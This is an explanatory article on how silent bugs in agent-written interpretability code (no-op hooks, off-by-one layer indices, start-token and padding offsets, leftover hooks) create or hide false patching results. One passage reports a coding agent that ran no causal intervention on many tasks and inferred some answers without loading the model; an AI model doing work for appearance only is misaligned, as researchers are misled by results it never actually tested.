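# Bugs in agent-written experiment code as a source of false interpretability results

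## What does an interpretability experiment do, and which parts does an agent write?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. Researchers typically claim that a certain part of the network does a certain job, and that changing that part changes the output in a predictable way. They test such a causal claim by running the network, altering something inside it and measuring the effect on the output.

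Some researchers now hand this work to agents, which are language models that write and run code in a loop and decide each next step from the output. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the field as a "dream problem" for such agents because most of the experiments need only a model and some computing power, and many of the claims can be tested by intervening on the model. But when an experiment consists entirely of code, any mistake in that code can affect the result. The program may run to the end and print a clean effect that comes from the mistake rather than from the network.

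### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the networks in question are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a running sum at each token position, which it calls the residual stream. The sum starts as the token's vector, and every layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in.

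Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information between positions by reading from the residual stream at one token and writing to it at another. The heads in a layer work in parallel (GPT-2 Small, a common test model, has twelve per layer), and each adds its own output to the residual stream. The MLP transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a more probable token.

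An activation is a vector that the network computes at one layer and one token position, and a circuit is a subset of the network's components that is said to carry out a particular task. The components add their outputs together, so a researcher can remove or replace one contribution and leave the others in place. This design also gives residual-stream vectors the same length at every layer and position, so code that uses the wrong one by mistake won't raise a shape error.

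### Hooks, ablation and patching

A researcher accesses an activation by attaching a hook, a function that reads or replaces the output of part of the network during a run. TransformerLens, Neel Nanda's open-source library for interpretability research, provides a place to attach a hook at every activation. The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* explains that the hook function receives the current activation and returns a new one, which the network then uses. The function can contain any Python code as long as it returns an array of the correct shape. The library can also save the activations from a run in an activation cache for later use.

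The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average, or to a value from another input. If the output gets worse, the component mattered, but it is often hard to say what for. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The activations encode that the text is English, that it concerns a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum, and zeroing an activation disturbs whichever of these it holds.

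Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from a run on a prompt that differs in a chosen respect. Patching from "The Louvre is in" identifies the components that deal with the landmark, since the language and sentence type stay the same. Patching from an Italian version of the original prompt identifies those that deal with language.

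The direction of a patch determines what it tests. The clean run uses the original prompt, and the corrupted run uses a changed prompt that calls for a different answer. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are enough to restore the original answer. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the model needs the clean ones to keep that answer. Suppose component C works only when both A and B are intact. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run then has no effect, while corrupting A alone in the clean run breaks the answer. Code that mixes up the two runs can therefore return a valid result for a different test from the one intended.

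### Paris and Berlin

A small invented example will serve from here on. The clean prompt is "The capital of France is", which calls for "Paris". The corrupted prompt is "The capital of Germany is", which calls for "Berlin". The prompts have the same number of tokens, so each position in one has a counterpart in the other. The metric is the logit difference, logit(Paris) minus logit(Berlin), at the final position. The experiment follows the three-run procedure that Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out:

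1. In the clean run, the code stores the activations and records the metric, here +3.0.
2. In the corrupted run, the code records the metric again, here -1.0.
3. In the patched run, the code feeds in the corrupted prompt once more but overwrites one activation with its stored clean value, then records the metric a third time.

The normalised effect E is the share of the gap between the corrupted and the clean run that the patch restores:

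$$E = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

If the patched run gives 1.0, then E = (1.0 - (-1.0)) / (3.0 - (-1.0)) = 2.0 / 4.0 = 0.5, so this one activation restores half of the gap. E is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean result. E can also fall outside that range. For example, a patched value of 5.0 would give 1.5.

The numbers above are made up, but the formula is standard. The TransformerLens notebook applies it to a task where the model must choose the right name, and GPT-2 Small scores 4.276 on the clean prompt and -2.738 on the corrupted one. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the same formula to study how models count letters.

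Subtracting the "Berlin" logit from the "Paris" logit cancels the effect of components that favour any capital city, since these raise both logits. But as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, the difference can rise either because "Paris" gains or because "Berlin" loses. The corrupted run favours "Berlin", so a patch that merely disrupts the model's computation, leaving it with no preference between the two cities, moves the metric from -1.0 to 0. This gives E = 0.25 without restoring any knowledge about France. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the individual logits as well.

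### What the agent writes

An agent working on this example might start from the hypothesis that the middle layers store the country's identity at the country's own token. It writes code that patches the residual stream there, runs the code, and reads E. It then decides whether to keep, refine or drop the hypothesis, and repeats the process.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built an agent called HyVE that observes each component of a network, forms a hypothesis about it and validates that hypothesis. It has up to five attempts at running code in each of the two coding stages, and up to three rounds of hypothesis and validation. One network it studied was a small transformer that computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The agent found that the first layer's MLP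 gave very different outputs for "x" and for other tokens, and hypothesised that this MLP was an "x" detector. It then swapped the outputs between the two kinds of token, which gave normalised effects of about 0.97 in one direction and 0.99 in the other. Khan and colleagues could confirm that the agent was right because they knew the network's circuit from its construction. The circuit of an ordinary trained model isn't known in advance, so a reader would have to rely mostly on effect sizes like these.

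*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that also chooses which features of the model to explain.

Designers decide how much of the experiment code an agent writes. HyVE writes unrestricted code, with an optional helper library for patching and ablation. Scribe, the in-house agent of the interpretability company Goodfire, also writes unrestricted code, in notebooks where it can run a few lines, look at the result and continue. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) can only call four fixed tools, one of which does activation patching, and a separate program executes the calls. The table lists the choices involved in writing any patching code, and who makes each one when the agent uses the fixed tool.

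| Choice | In the Paris/Berlin example | With the patching tool of Haklay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hook | Replace the residual stream, or the output of a head or MLP | The tool attaches it; the agent picks a head or an MLP |
| Layer | Which layer to patch | The agent |
| Position | The country's token, or another one | The agent, separately for each prompt |
| Stored activations | From the clean run | The tool stores them; the agent supplies both prompts |
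| Baseline (the run or set of components to compare with) | The corrupted run | The tool: the unpatched run on the source prompt |
| Metric | logit(Paris) - logit(Berlin) | The tool reports changes in probability; the agent may name the tokens |

Fixed tools remove several of the agent's chances to make errors, but not all of them. For example, the agent can still specify the wrong token position. The documentation that Haklay and colleagues give their agent includes a sample call on the text "The capital city of France is Paris. The capital city of Italy is", with a comment that labels position 10 as "Italy". Counting from zero, with the full stop as its own token, "Italy" is at position 12, or 13 if the model adds a start marker, but the call would still run.

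A single bug in a fixed tool can also affect many results. The agent in Haklay and colleagues' study made 6,382 tool calls, and a fault in the patching tool would have affected every patching result in the same way. Someone can test such a tool thoroughly once, while an agent writes free code for each experiment and can make new mistakes every time. But free code lets the agent run experiments that no tool-builder foresaw.

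It also leaves the agent free to run no real experiment. Khan and colleagues gave the coding agent Claude Code the same 31 tasks as HyVE but no prescribed workflow. Claude Code carried out a causal intervention in only 15 tasks, relied on observation alone in 12, and in the other 4 inferred the task from the examples without loading the model.

### Crashes, silent errors and misleading methods

The most common visible sign that an agent's experiment has gone wrong is a crash. The code refers to an activation by a name that does not exist, or combines arrays of incompatible shapes, and the program stops with an error message. HyVE passes that message back to the agent, which can revise the code. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that re-runs interpretability research done by people and other agents. It reports the same pattern: shape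 errors often turned up early in agents' work, and the agents fixed them in the next blocks of code. Crashes use up attempts and can leave a hypothesis untested, but they do not produce false results when the program stops before printing any numbers.

A silent error is a mistake in code that produces a wrong number without raising an error message. The TransformerLens notebook contains a harmless example. Its text describes ablating head 7 in the first layer, but the code sets the head's index to 8. The program runs, and the model's loss (its prediction error) rises from 3.999 to 5.453. The increase comes from removing a different head from the one in the text, and nothing in the output shows the mismatch. If an agent had written this code to test a hypothesis about head 7, it would have had a strong result and no reason to check the code again.

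Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* points out that an agent writing ordinary software can run a test suite after each change, but research has no equivalent signal that a result is correct. The usual statistics on agents' code do not provide one either. Khan and colleagues, for instance, measure execution success as the share of code runs that finish without an error, so a run with a silent error counts as a success.

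A method can mislead even when the code has no bugs. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that replace only an activation's component along one chosen direction. That direction can be the sum of two others, one that differs between the prompts but has no influence on the output, and one that could influence the output but normally stays the same. The patch then uses the difference in the first to switch on the second, producing the expected answer through a pathway the model does not ordinarily use. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject that label because they regard the effect as simply a fact about how networks represent information.

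Debugging will not settle which side is right, because a second programmer who writes the same subspace patch from scratch should get the same number as the first. If either program has a silent error, the two numbers will usually differ, unless both programmers made the same mistake.

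## What happens when a hook edits the wrong activation, or none?

A hook is a few lines long, and many wrong versions run without raising an error. The Paris/Berlin experiment shows how they change the normalised effect E. The clean run scores +3.0 and the corrupted run scores -1.0. We assume the model has twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11, as GPT-2 Small does. In the code below, `clean` holds activations stored from the clean run and `pos` is the position of the country's token.

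### A hook that changes nothing

PyTorch, the programming library underneath nearly all of this code, keeps activations in arrays called tensors. It runs a hook just after a module (a layer, an MLP or some other building block) has computed its output. Each of these three hooks looks as if it patches the country's activation:

```python
def rebind(module, args, output):
    new = output.clone()
    new[:, pos] = clean[:, pos]
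    output = new                      # no effect

def write_in_place(module, args, output):
    output[:, pos] = clean[:, pos]    # works

def return_new(module, args, output):
    new = output.clone()
    new[:, pos] = clean[:, pos]
    return new                        # works
```

The function `rebind` makes a correctly patched copy and names it `output`, but that name exists only inside the function. Because `rebind` has no return statement, it returns `None`. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.module* shows that the library uses a hook's result only if it is not `None`, so the network continues with the original tensor. The patched run scores -1.0, the same as the corrupted run, and E is 0. An agent would conclude that this layer does not store the country's identity at that token or, if it used the same hook on all twelve layers, that no layer does.

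An in-place edit takes effect because the hook receives the same tensor that the network uses next. Some posts online wrongly claim that the edit is lost unless the function also returns the tensor. This confusion comes partly from the documentation. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* says to return `None` to leave the activation unchanged, which works only if the function hasn't already edited it in place. In the TransformerLens demo notebook, the hook returns the edited tensor by convention, and the text correctly adds that an in-place edit doesn't strictly need the return. Older advice can also be misleading. A forum thread, *Modify output forward hooks*, quotes PyTorch code that raised an error whenever a forward hook returned a value, although the documentation for version 1.1.0 already allowed it. An agent may well have seen all of these rules in its training data.

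An in-place edit still has to reach the original tensor. Consider this line:

```python
output.float()[:, pos] = clean[:, pos]
```

The call to `float()` converts a tensor to 32-bit numbers. If the model already uses 32-bit numbers, the call hands back the same tensor and the patch works. If the model uses 16-bit numbers, as large models usually do, the call makes a copy, and the patch goes into the copy and disappears. The same script can then find a real effect in a small test model and E = 0 in a large one, and an agent comparing them might report that only the small model has the mechanism. (In-place edits can also damage the stored activations, which is a caching problem.)

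A library update can disable a hook that used to work. Many researchers load open models through the transformers library of the company Hugging Face. In version 4.54, as Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, reports, the layers of Qwen and Llama models began to return a tensor directly instead of a tuple (a fixed list) containing it, and this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. An ablation of the country's token shows how that can happen:

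```python
def ablate(module, args, output):
    output[0][:, pos] = 0
```

Under the old version, `output[0]` takes the tensor out of the tuple, and the line zeroes the whole vector at the country's position. Under the new version, `output[0]` is the first prompt in the batch, so the colon runs over its tokens and `pos` selects one coordinate of each token's vector. The hook then zeroes one number out of several thousand at every token. This usually changes very little, so the agent reports that the model doesn't need the country's token.

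An E of exactly 0 can also be correct. The words "The capital of" are the same in both prompts, and each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations at those words are identical in the two runs. Patching them therefore has no effect, even when the patch works correctly.

### The right layer, the wrong point

A layer offers many places to attach a hook, and several of them hold vectors of the same length. In GPT-2 Small, each of a layer's twelve attention heads produces 64 numbers per token. The model lays these end to end, which makes 768 numbers, and multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them into an output of 768 numbers. PyTorch's module hooks reach only a module's inputs and outputs, as the documentation of the patching library graphpatch points out, so a hook on the attention module's output sees the numbers after mixing. An agent that wants to ablate head 3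 might still write:

```python
def ablate_head_3(module, args, output):
    output[0][:, :, 3*64:4*64] = 0    # attached to the attention module
```

The code runs because the mixing matrix's input and output both have 768 entries. But each of the 64 output entries it zeroes combines contributions from all twelve heads. A loop over the heads would return twelve different effects, and the agent could rank them and name the most important "head", although none of them measures the effect of a single head. The code should zero the slice in the matrix's input instead.

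A similar mistake can happen in the MLP. GPT-2 Small's MLP expands each 768-number vector into 3,072 inner activations, or neurons, and compresses them back to 768. In TransformerLens, layer 8's inner activations are at `blocks.8.mlp.hook_post` and its MLP output is at `blocks.8.hook_mlp_out`. If an agent means to ablate neuron 300 but hooks the output, it zeroes coordinate 300 of the output, to which all 3,072 neurons contribute. The same mistake with neuron 2,000 would crash because the output has no such coordinate, so only the first quarter of the neurons can produce a silent error. Patching the whole vector at the wrong hook is harmless, because the MLP's output depends only on its inner activations and patching either one gives the same E.

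Some hook points have activations of the same shape. In GPT-2 Small, for example, a head's values (the information it can read from each token) have the same shape as its output (the information it has gathered at each token). The TransformerLens notebook ablates a head by zeroing its values, while TransformerLens' page on hooks zeroes the output. Both methods remove the head's contribution when applied at every position, but they can give different results at a single position. Suppose a head carries information about France from the token "France" to the final token, "is". Zeroing the head's output at "is" removes that information. Zeroing its values at "is" only prevents the head from reading "is" itself, so the information from "France" still arrives, and the agent sees an effect near 0 even though the head moves that information.

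Leaving out one word can produce the opposite mistake. In a Llama model, these two lines attach the same hook to different places:

```python
model.model.layers[3].register_forward_hook(patch)      # residual stream
model.model.layers[3].mlp.register_forward_hook(patch)  # MLP output only
```

Without `.mlp`, the hook replaces the running sum of everything up to and including layer 3, which includes the embedding of the country's token. If the stored activations come from the same place, a patch this early has almost the same effect as changing "Germany" to "France" in the prompt. E might come out at 0.95, and the agent would report that the MLP in layer 3 identifies the country, even though the MLP may have contributed nothing.

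Confusing the residual stream before a layer with the stream after it usually shifts a finding by one layer. The sweep in the TransformerLens notebook patches the stream at the start of each layer and labels the rows by layer, so the notebook includes a warning that the heads that move the information are in layers 7 and 8, not 8 and 9. An agent that missed this would then ablate heads in the wrong layer.

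### A layer index off by one

Many scripts read activations from Hugging Face's list of hidden states instead of using a hook. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* describes the list as the output of the embeddings (the token vectors before any layer has acted) followed by the output of each layer. A model with twelve layers therefore has thirteen entries. Entry 0 is the embedding, and entry 8 is the residual stream after layer 7. The following code mixes the two ways of counting:

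```python
out = model(**clean_prompt, output_hidden_states=True)
clean = out.hidden_states[8]                              # after layer 7
model.model.layers[8].register_forward_hook(return_new)   # after layer 8
```

The patch inserts the clean vector from after layer 7 where the vector from after layer 8 belongs. This restores the clean information up to layer 7 but deletes whatever layer 8 would have added at that token. If layer 8 adds little, E is close to the right value and nobody notices the bug. If it adds something that later layers depend on, E might fall from 0.5 to 0.2, and the agent would report that the country's identity fades at layer 8, when in fact the code removed layer 8's contribution.

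An agent that knows about the offset can still correct for it in the wrong direction. The output of layer `n` is at `hidden_states[n + 1]`. If the agent writes `hidden_states[n - 1]`, layer 0 becomes entry -1. Python counts negative indices from the end of the list, so the activations labelled "layer 0" come from the end of the network. A probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) would easily find "Paris" in them at the final token, and the agent might then claim that the answer is present from the first layer.

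Hugging Face also warns that some models normalise the last hidden state before returning it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) confirms this for Qwen2 and Llama in version 5.19.0 of the library. The middle hidden states are the raw residual stream, but the last one comes after the final RMS normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. This affected the paper little, because only one of its runs had selected the last layer.

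This matters more when code converts the last entry into logits. Such code usually normalises the residual stream, then multiplies it by the matrix that gives each token its score. If the entry is already normalised, this applies the normalisation's learned weights twice. Suppose a two-coordinate vector is (1, 1) after rescaling and the learned weights are 2 and 1. Normalising once gives (2, 1), and normalising again gives about (2.53, 0.63). If the "Paris" logit were the first coordinate and the "Berlin" logit the second, the second normalisation would raise the logit difference from 1.0 to 1.9 with no change in the model.

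This mistake has appeared in a submitted paper. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a study of why language models give wrong answers when the right ones can be decoded from their activations, lists double normalisation among the faults in its earlier code. The code also calculated the effects of patches by adding up component contributions, without running the network. Several numbers and one conclusion changed after the corrections.

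### Patching the last layer where the model's answer is read

Some patches must give E = 1 whatever the network has learned. Let r be the residual stream after the last layer, at the final token. The model computes its next-token logits from r alone:

$$\text{logits} = W_U \, \text{norm}(r)$$

Here norm is the final normalisation and W_U is the matrix that turns a vector into one score per token. No attention takes place after this point, so no other token can influence the result. The patch replaces the corrupted r with the clean one:

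$$r = r_{\text{clean}} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{logits} = W_U \, \text{norm}(r_{\text{clean}}) = \text{logits}_{\text{clean}}$$

The patched run must therefore score exactly what the clean run scored, which is 3.0:

$$E = \frac{3.0 - (-1.0)}{3.0 - (-1.0)} = 1$$

This derivation doesn't depend on how the network computed r, so a network with random weights would also give E = 1, provided its clean and corrupted scores differ. An agent that reports "patching layer 11 fully restores the answer, so layer 11 retrieves the capital" is drawing a conclusion about layer 11 from a property of every transformer of this design.

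Agents can easily run this patch without meaning to. Smithery's *transformer lens interpretability*, a set of instructions for coding agents, includes a sweep that patches the residual stream after every layer at every position, with Paris and Rome as the two answers. One cell of the resulting grid, the last layer at the last position, has to match the clean run. The sweep is still useful because the other cells can vary. But an agent that looks for the largest effect in the grid can be misled, because the last-layer, last-position cell will be at or near the top every time.

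Patching all positions at once extends the problem to every layer. The patching example in TransformerLens' page on hooks replaces the entire residual stream after layer 5 with the clean version. The later layers then receive only clean activations, so they must produce the clean answer. The example's syntax is correct, but an agent that loops it over twelve layers will get E = 1 at every layer and may report that the country's identity is fully present throughout the network.

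Even a correct sweep over single positions has values that are known in advance. In the Paris/Berlin example the prompts differ only at the country's token, which settles four of them:

| Position patched | Before the first layer | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Country's token | E = 1: the patch turns "Germany" into "France" | E = 0: no later step carries it to the final token |
| Final token, "is" | E = 0: the token is the same in both prompts | E = 1: the logits depend on this vector alone |

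The effect therefore has to move from the country's token to the final token somewhere in the network, possibly through other tokens. The experiment can show at which layers it moves, but the movement itself isn't a finding.

### Hooks left attached

A hook stays on the model until something removes it. The following loop is supposed to measure the effect of silencing each of five heads in layer 9, one at a time, in the clean run. The function `metric` returns the logit difference.

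```python
before = metric(model(clean_tokens))
for head in range(5):
    def ablate(z, hook, head=head):
        z[:, :, head] = 0
        return z
    model.add_hook("blocks.9.attn.hook_z", ablate)
    print(before - metric(model(clean_tokens)))
```

The loop never removes a hook, so the first pass ablates head 0, the second ablates heads 0 and 1, and the last ablates all five. Suppose ablating any one head lowers the metric by 0.1 and the effects add up. The loop then prints drops of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The agent sees importance growing steadily from head 0 to head 4, although the five heads are equally important. If the agent ran the loop backwards, head 0 would score 0.5 and head 4 would score 0.1. The same mistake in a loop over layers makes late layers look more important than early ones, which is harder to spot because a reader might expect that pattern anyway.

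PyTorch hooks stay attached until they are removed, and TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedRootModule module* calls this their main "footgun". It warns that someone who writes a faulty hook and then adds a corrected version still has the faulty one attached. The library's `run_with_hooks` function removes hooks after each run by default, but users have to switch this off when they work with gradients. The TransformerLens notebook notes that an error inside a hook can also stop the function before it removes the hooks.

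Hooks left over from earlier attempts are a particular risk for agents, which often correct their code by trial and error. An agent that works in a notebook, as Goodfire's Scribe does, keeps the same model in memory between attempts. If it runs a cell that attaches a hook to add a vector to the residual stream, then runs the cell again, the vector is added twice. The duplicate does no harm if the hook only sets a head to zero. A script that reloads the model for each attempt avoids leftover hooks, though a loop inside the script can still add duplicate hooks.

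Loops can also make too few edits. Here an agent prepares five hooks in order to silence all five heads at once, using a helper function `zero` that sets one head's output to zero:

```python
hooks = [(name, lambda z, hook: zero(z, head)) for head in range(5)]
```

Python looks up the value of `head` when a hook runs, and by then the loop has finished with `head` equal to 4, so all five hooks silence head 4. The metric falls by 0.1 instead of 0.5, and the agent may conclude that the heads are redundant, since removing five seems to lower the metric no more than removing one. Writing `head=head`, as in the earlier loop, stores the value when the hook is created.

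### Which errors hide an effect, and which create one?

The effect of a hook that edits the wrong activation, or none, depends on the number it produces and on what the hypothesis predicts. The table assumes the common case, in which the agent expects an intervention to change the output.

| Mistake | Typical number | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The hook changes nothing | E = 0 | Hides a real effect |
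| All hooks in a list silence the same head | 0.1 instead of 0.5 | Hides most of a joint effect |
| Slice of the mixed attention output taken for a head | Any size | Can hide a head's effect or create one |
| Residual stream patched instead of the MLP's output | E near 1 in early layers | Creates an effect for the MLP |
| Layer index off by one | Often close to the true value | Moves an effect to another layer, or weakens it |
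| Last hidden state normalised twice | 1.0 becomes 1.9 in the example | Can create or hide a difference |
| Last layer patched at the final token | E = 1 | Creates a finding out of the network's structure |
| Hooks left attached in a loop | 0.1 rising to 0.5 | Creates a false ranking |

A hook that does nothing will appear to confirm a hypothesis that predicts no change. Researchers often test a proposed circuit by ablating every component outside it and checking that the model can still do the task. If the ablation hook has no effect, the logit difference stays at 3.0 and the circuit appears to preserve 100% of the model's performance. Any set of components would get the same score, even one chosen at random.

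## How does a wrong token position produce a false finding?

A hook can be at the right point in the right layer and still edit the wrong token. The code selects the token by an integer, such as `pos = 4`, without checking that the token at that position is "France". TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py*, which lists the code for the library's activation cache, includes a warning that keeping track of indexes and dimensions will be the biggest source of bugs.

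### An extra token at the start

Many models expect a beginning-of-sequence token, a special marker in front of the text. TransformerLens adds one by default, even for models such as GPT-2 that did not need it in training. The weights that an attention head gives to the tokens it can see must add up to one, so a head with nothing to do usually puts its weight on the first token. The marker gives it a harmless place to rest. It also moves every other token along by one:

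| Index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a start token | The | capital | of | France | is | |
| With a start token | start | The | capital | of | France | is |

Suppose an agent splits the clean prompt with Hugging Face's GPT-2 tokenizer, which adds no start token, and finds "France" at index 3. It then runs the experiment in TransformerLens, which adds a start token by default, so index 3 is "of". The two prompts are identical up to and including "of", so E is exactly 0 at every layer. The agent reports that the model doesn't store the country's identity at the country's token.

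The opposite error produces a more convincing false result. If the agent counts positions with the start token included but runs the model without it, index 4 is the final token, "is". E rises from 0 to 1 across the layers at that token, so the agent gets a rising curve labeled "France", when the true curve for "France" falls. The agent might then report that the model gradually works out which country it is reading about.

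The start token can also be present in one run and missing from the other. If only the clean run has it, index 3 is "of" in the stored clean activations and "Germany" in the corrupted run. An early patch then overwrites "Germany" with "of". If this makes the two capitals equally likely, E is 0.25, even though the patch supplied no information about France.

TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), a listing of the library's main model code, advises switching the start token off when tokenizing a fragment of a larger prompt. It says off-by-one position errors usually come from this setting. For example, an agent might tokenize "The capital of" and " France is" separately and join the results. The default setting puts a second start token at index 4 and moves "France" to index 5. A patch at index 4 then copies one start token over another, so E is again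 0.

A run with a start token and a run without one are not comparable, even if the token index is correct in both. The library's notebook gives GPT-2 Small a sentence in which Mary hands a bottle of milk to Claire. The logit difference in favour of "Claire" is 6.754 with a start token and 2.782 without one.

### Names that split, and prompts of different lengths

GPT-2's tokenizer treats " Claire", with a leading space, as one token. At the start of a text, where there is no space, it splits the name into "Cl" and "aire". An agent that calculates positions by counting the tokens in part of a prompt can therefore get the wrong index. Suppose it counts the tokens in "The capital of ", including the trailing space. The tokenizer makes that space a separate token, so the count is four and the agent looks for the country at index 4. In the full prompt, the space is part of the token " France",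 which is at index 3 when there is no start token.

Other tokenizers also insert extra tokens. Llama 2's tokenizer adds a space at the start of the text. To handle this, the code in *I blame the tokenizer* (2024) puts a globe emoji in front of the text, checks that the first two tokens are the space and the emoji, and removes both. It then finds the position of the last real token by counting the real tokens that remain and subtracting one. A comment beside that line includes the phrase "another two more", referring to the space and the emoji, which the code has already removed. If an agent changed the line to match the comment, the code would read a token two places too early.

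Prompt pairs cause trouble when the names differ in length. Suppose the agent replaces Germany with a country whose name takes three tokens. With the start token, the clean prompt still has six tokens and the corrupted one now has eight:

| Index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | start | The | capital | of | France | is | | |
| Corrupted | start | The | capital | of | name, part 1 | name, part 2 | name, part 3 | is |

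The agent takes index 5 from the clean prompt, where it is the final token, and patches index 5 in the corrupted run. This writes the vector for "is" over the middle of the country's name. In early layers, the damage to the name can change the metric and look like a partial effect. After the last layer, E is 0, whereas patching the real final token would give 1.

When a name is split into several tokens, the agent must also choose which one to patch. Tokens attend only backwards, so no vector in the network can reflect the whole name before its last token. If two countries' names share a first token, patching that token gives E = 0 at every layer, even though the code does exactly what the agent asked. The TransformerLens notebook recommends starting with prompts that have the same total length and whose key words are single tokens in matching positions. That avoids the problem but limits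 the study to countries with single-token names.

### Padding

Running several prompts at once means storing them in a rectangular array, so the tokenizer fills up the shorter ones with padding tokens. It can put these on the right or on the left. Suppose the agent adds a second wording, "The capital city of France is", which is one token longer:

| Index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
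| Short prompt, padded right | start | The | capital | of | France | is | pad |
| Short prompt, padded left | pad | start | The | capital | of | France | is |
| Long prompt | start | The | capital | city | of | France | is |

Many scripts read the model's answer at index -1, the last position in the array. With padding on the right, that position holds a padding token in the short prompt, so the logits there predict what follows a padding token. The gap between the clean and corrupted runs may then be tiny. If those runs score 0.31 and 0.29 and a patched run happens to score 0.33, E is 2.0.

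Patching the last layer at index -1 doesn't expose this mistake, because the code reads the answer at the same wrong position it patches. E is therefore 1, just as it would be at the real final token.

With left padding, index -1 is still correct for every prompt, but an index counted from the front is wrong for any prompt that was padded. In the short prompt, index 4 was "France" when the agent ran it alone, but is "of" after padding. TransformerLens pads on the right in the notebook's example, but its text-generation function always pads multiple prompts on the left. An agent can therefore measure positions correctly with one TransformerLens function and then use them in another where they no longer apply.

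Counting the real tokens and subtracting one gives the index of the last real token only when the padding is on the right. The short prompt has six real tokens, including the start token, so this method gives index 5. With padding on the left, index 5 is "France". GPT-2 creates another problem because its start token and padding token have the same number, 50256. Code that counts every token other than 50256 also leaves out the start token, so it counts five tokens and picks index 4, which is "France" even with padding on the right.

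In both cases the code reads the logit difference at the country's token. Patching that token after the last layer then gives E = 1 where a correct experiment gives 0. The country's token would appear to determine the answer at every layer, so the agent might conclude that the model never moves the information to the end of the prompt.

### Generation with a key-value cache

Each run so far has processed a whole prompt once. When a model generates text, it runs once for every new token. At each step, every attention head uses two vectors, a key and a value, for each earlier token. Libraries store these vectors in a key-value cache, which is separate from the activation cache, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. TransformerLens does this by default, so the first step processes the whole prompt and every later step processes only the newest token.

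A hook runs at each step, so its index changes meaning after the first one:

| Step | Index 0 | Index 4 | Index -1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | start | France | is |
| Later steps, key-value cache on | newest token | doesn't exist | newest token |
| Later steps, key-value cache off | start | France | newest token |

Suppose an agent wants to know whether the model needs the start token to write fluent text, and ablates it during generation:

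```python
def ablate_start(resid, hook):
    resid[:, 0] = 0
    return resid
```

With the key-value cache on, the hook erases the start token's residual stream in the first step, as the agent intended. From the second step on, it erases the residual stream of each newly generated token instead. The text will probably become incoherent, and the agent reports that fluent writing depends on the start token. Switching off the cache should affect only speed, but it would make the same hook edit the start token at every step.

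Index -1 has a similar problem. Suppose the agent stores the clean vector for "is" after the last layer and writes it to index -1 in the corrupted run. The first generated token is then the clean answer, "Paris". The hook writes the same vector again at the second and third steps, which produces the same logits each time. With greedy decoding, the model prints "Paris Paris Paris". If the edit is in an earlier layer, the repetition is harder to recognise, and the agent may report that the edit had a lasting effect that keeps the output on the topic of France.

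Index 4 at least causes a crash in the second step, because the array is then too short. An agent will often fix that by making the hook act only when the array is long enough. This is correct if the agent meant to patch only the prompt, since later steps still use the keys and values that the model computed from the patched activations. But if the agent meant to intervene at every step, the repaired hook intervenes only in the first, which may be why the result is weak. A slice, `resid[:, 4:5] = 0`, also skips the later steps, but without a crash, because Python and PyTorch treat a slice beyond the end as empty.

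TransformerLens counts the tokens the model has already processed so that it can assign each new token the correct position. A hook receives only the current activation and the hook point, so its code has to keep a separate count.

### A score that measured the wrong token

Position errors also affect experiments that only read activations. A well-documented case involves induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier and the model has just read "A" again, an induction head attends to the earlier "B" and makes "B" more likely as the next token.

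*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) identifies induction heads by running the model on a repeated sequence of random tokens. One of its measures, the prefix-matching score, is the average attention from a head to the token it should copy. Because the tokens are random, the model can't predict the continuation from ordinary patterns in language.

Take a sequence of N = 4 tokens, repeated once:

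| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | D | A | B | C | D |

Let q be the position the head attends from (the query) and k the position it attends to (the key). At q = 5 the model has just read the second B and must predict C. The earlier B is N places back, at q - N = 1. The token to copy comes right after it, at q - N + 1 = 2. If a(q, k) is the attention from q to k, the score is therefore

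$$S = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{q=N}^{2N-2} a(q,\; q-N+1)$$

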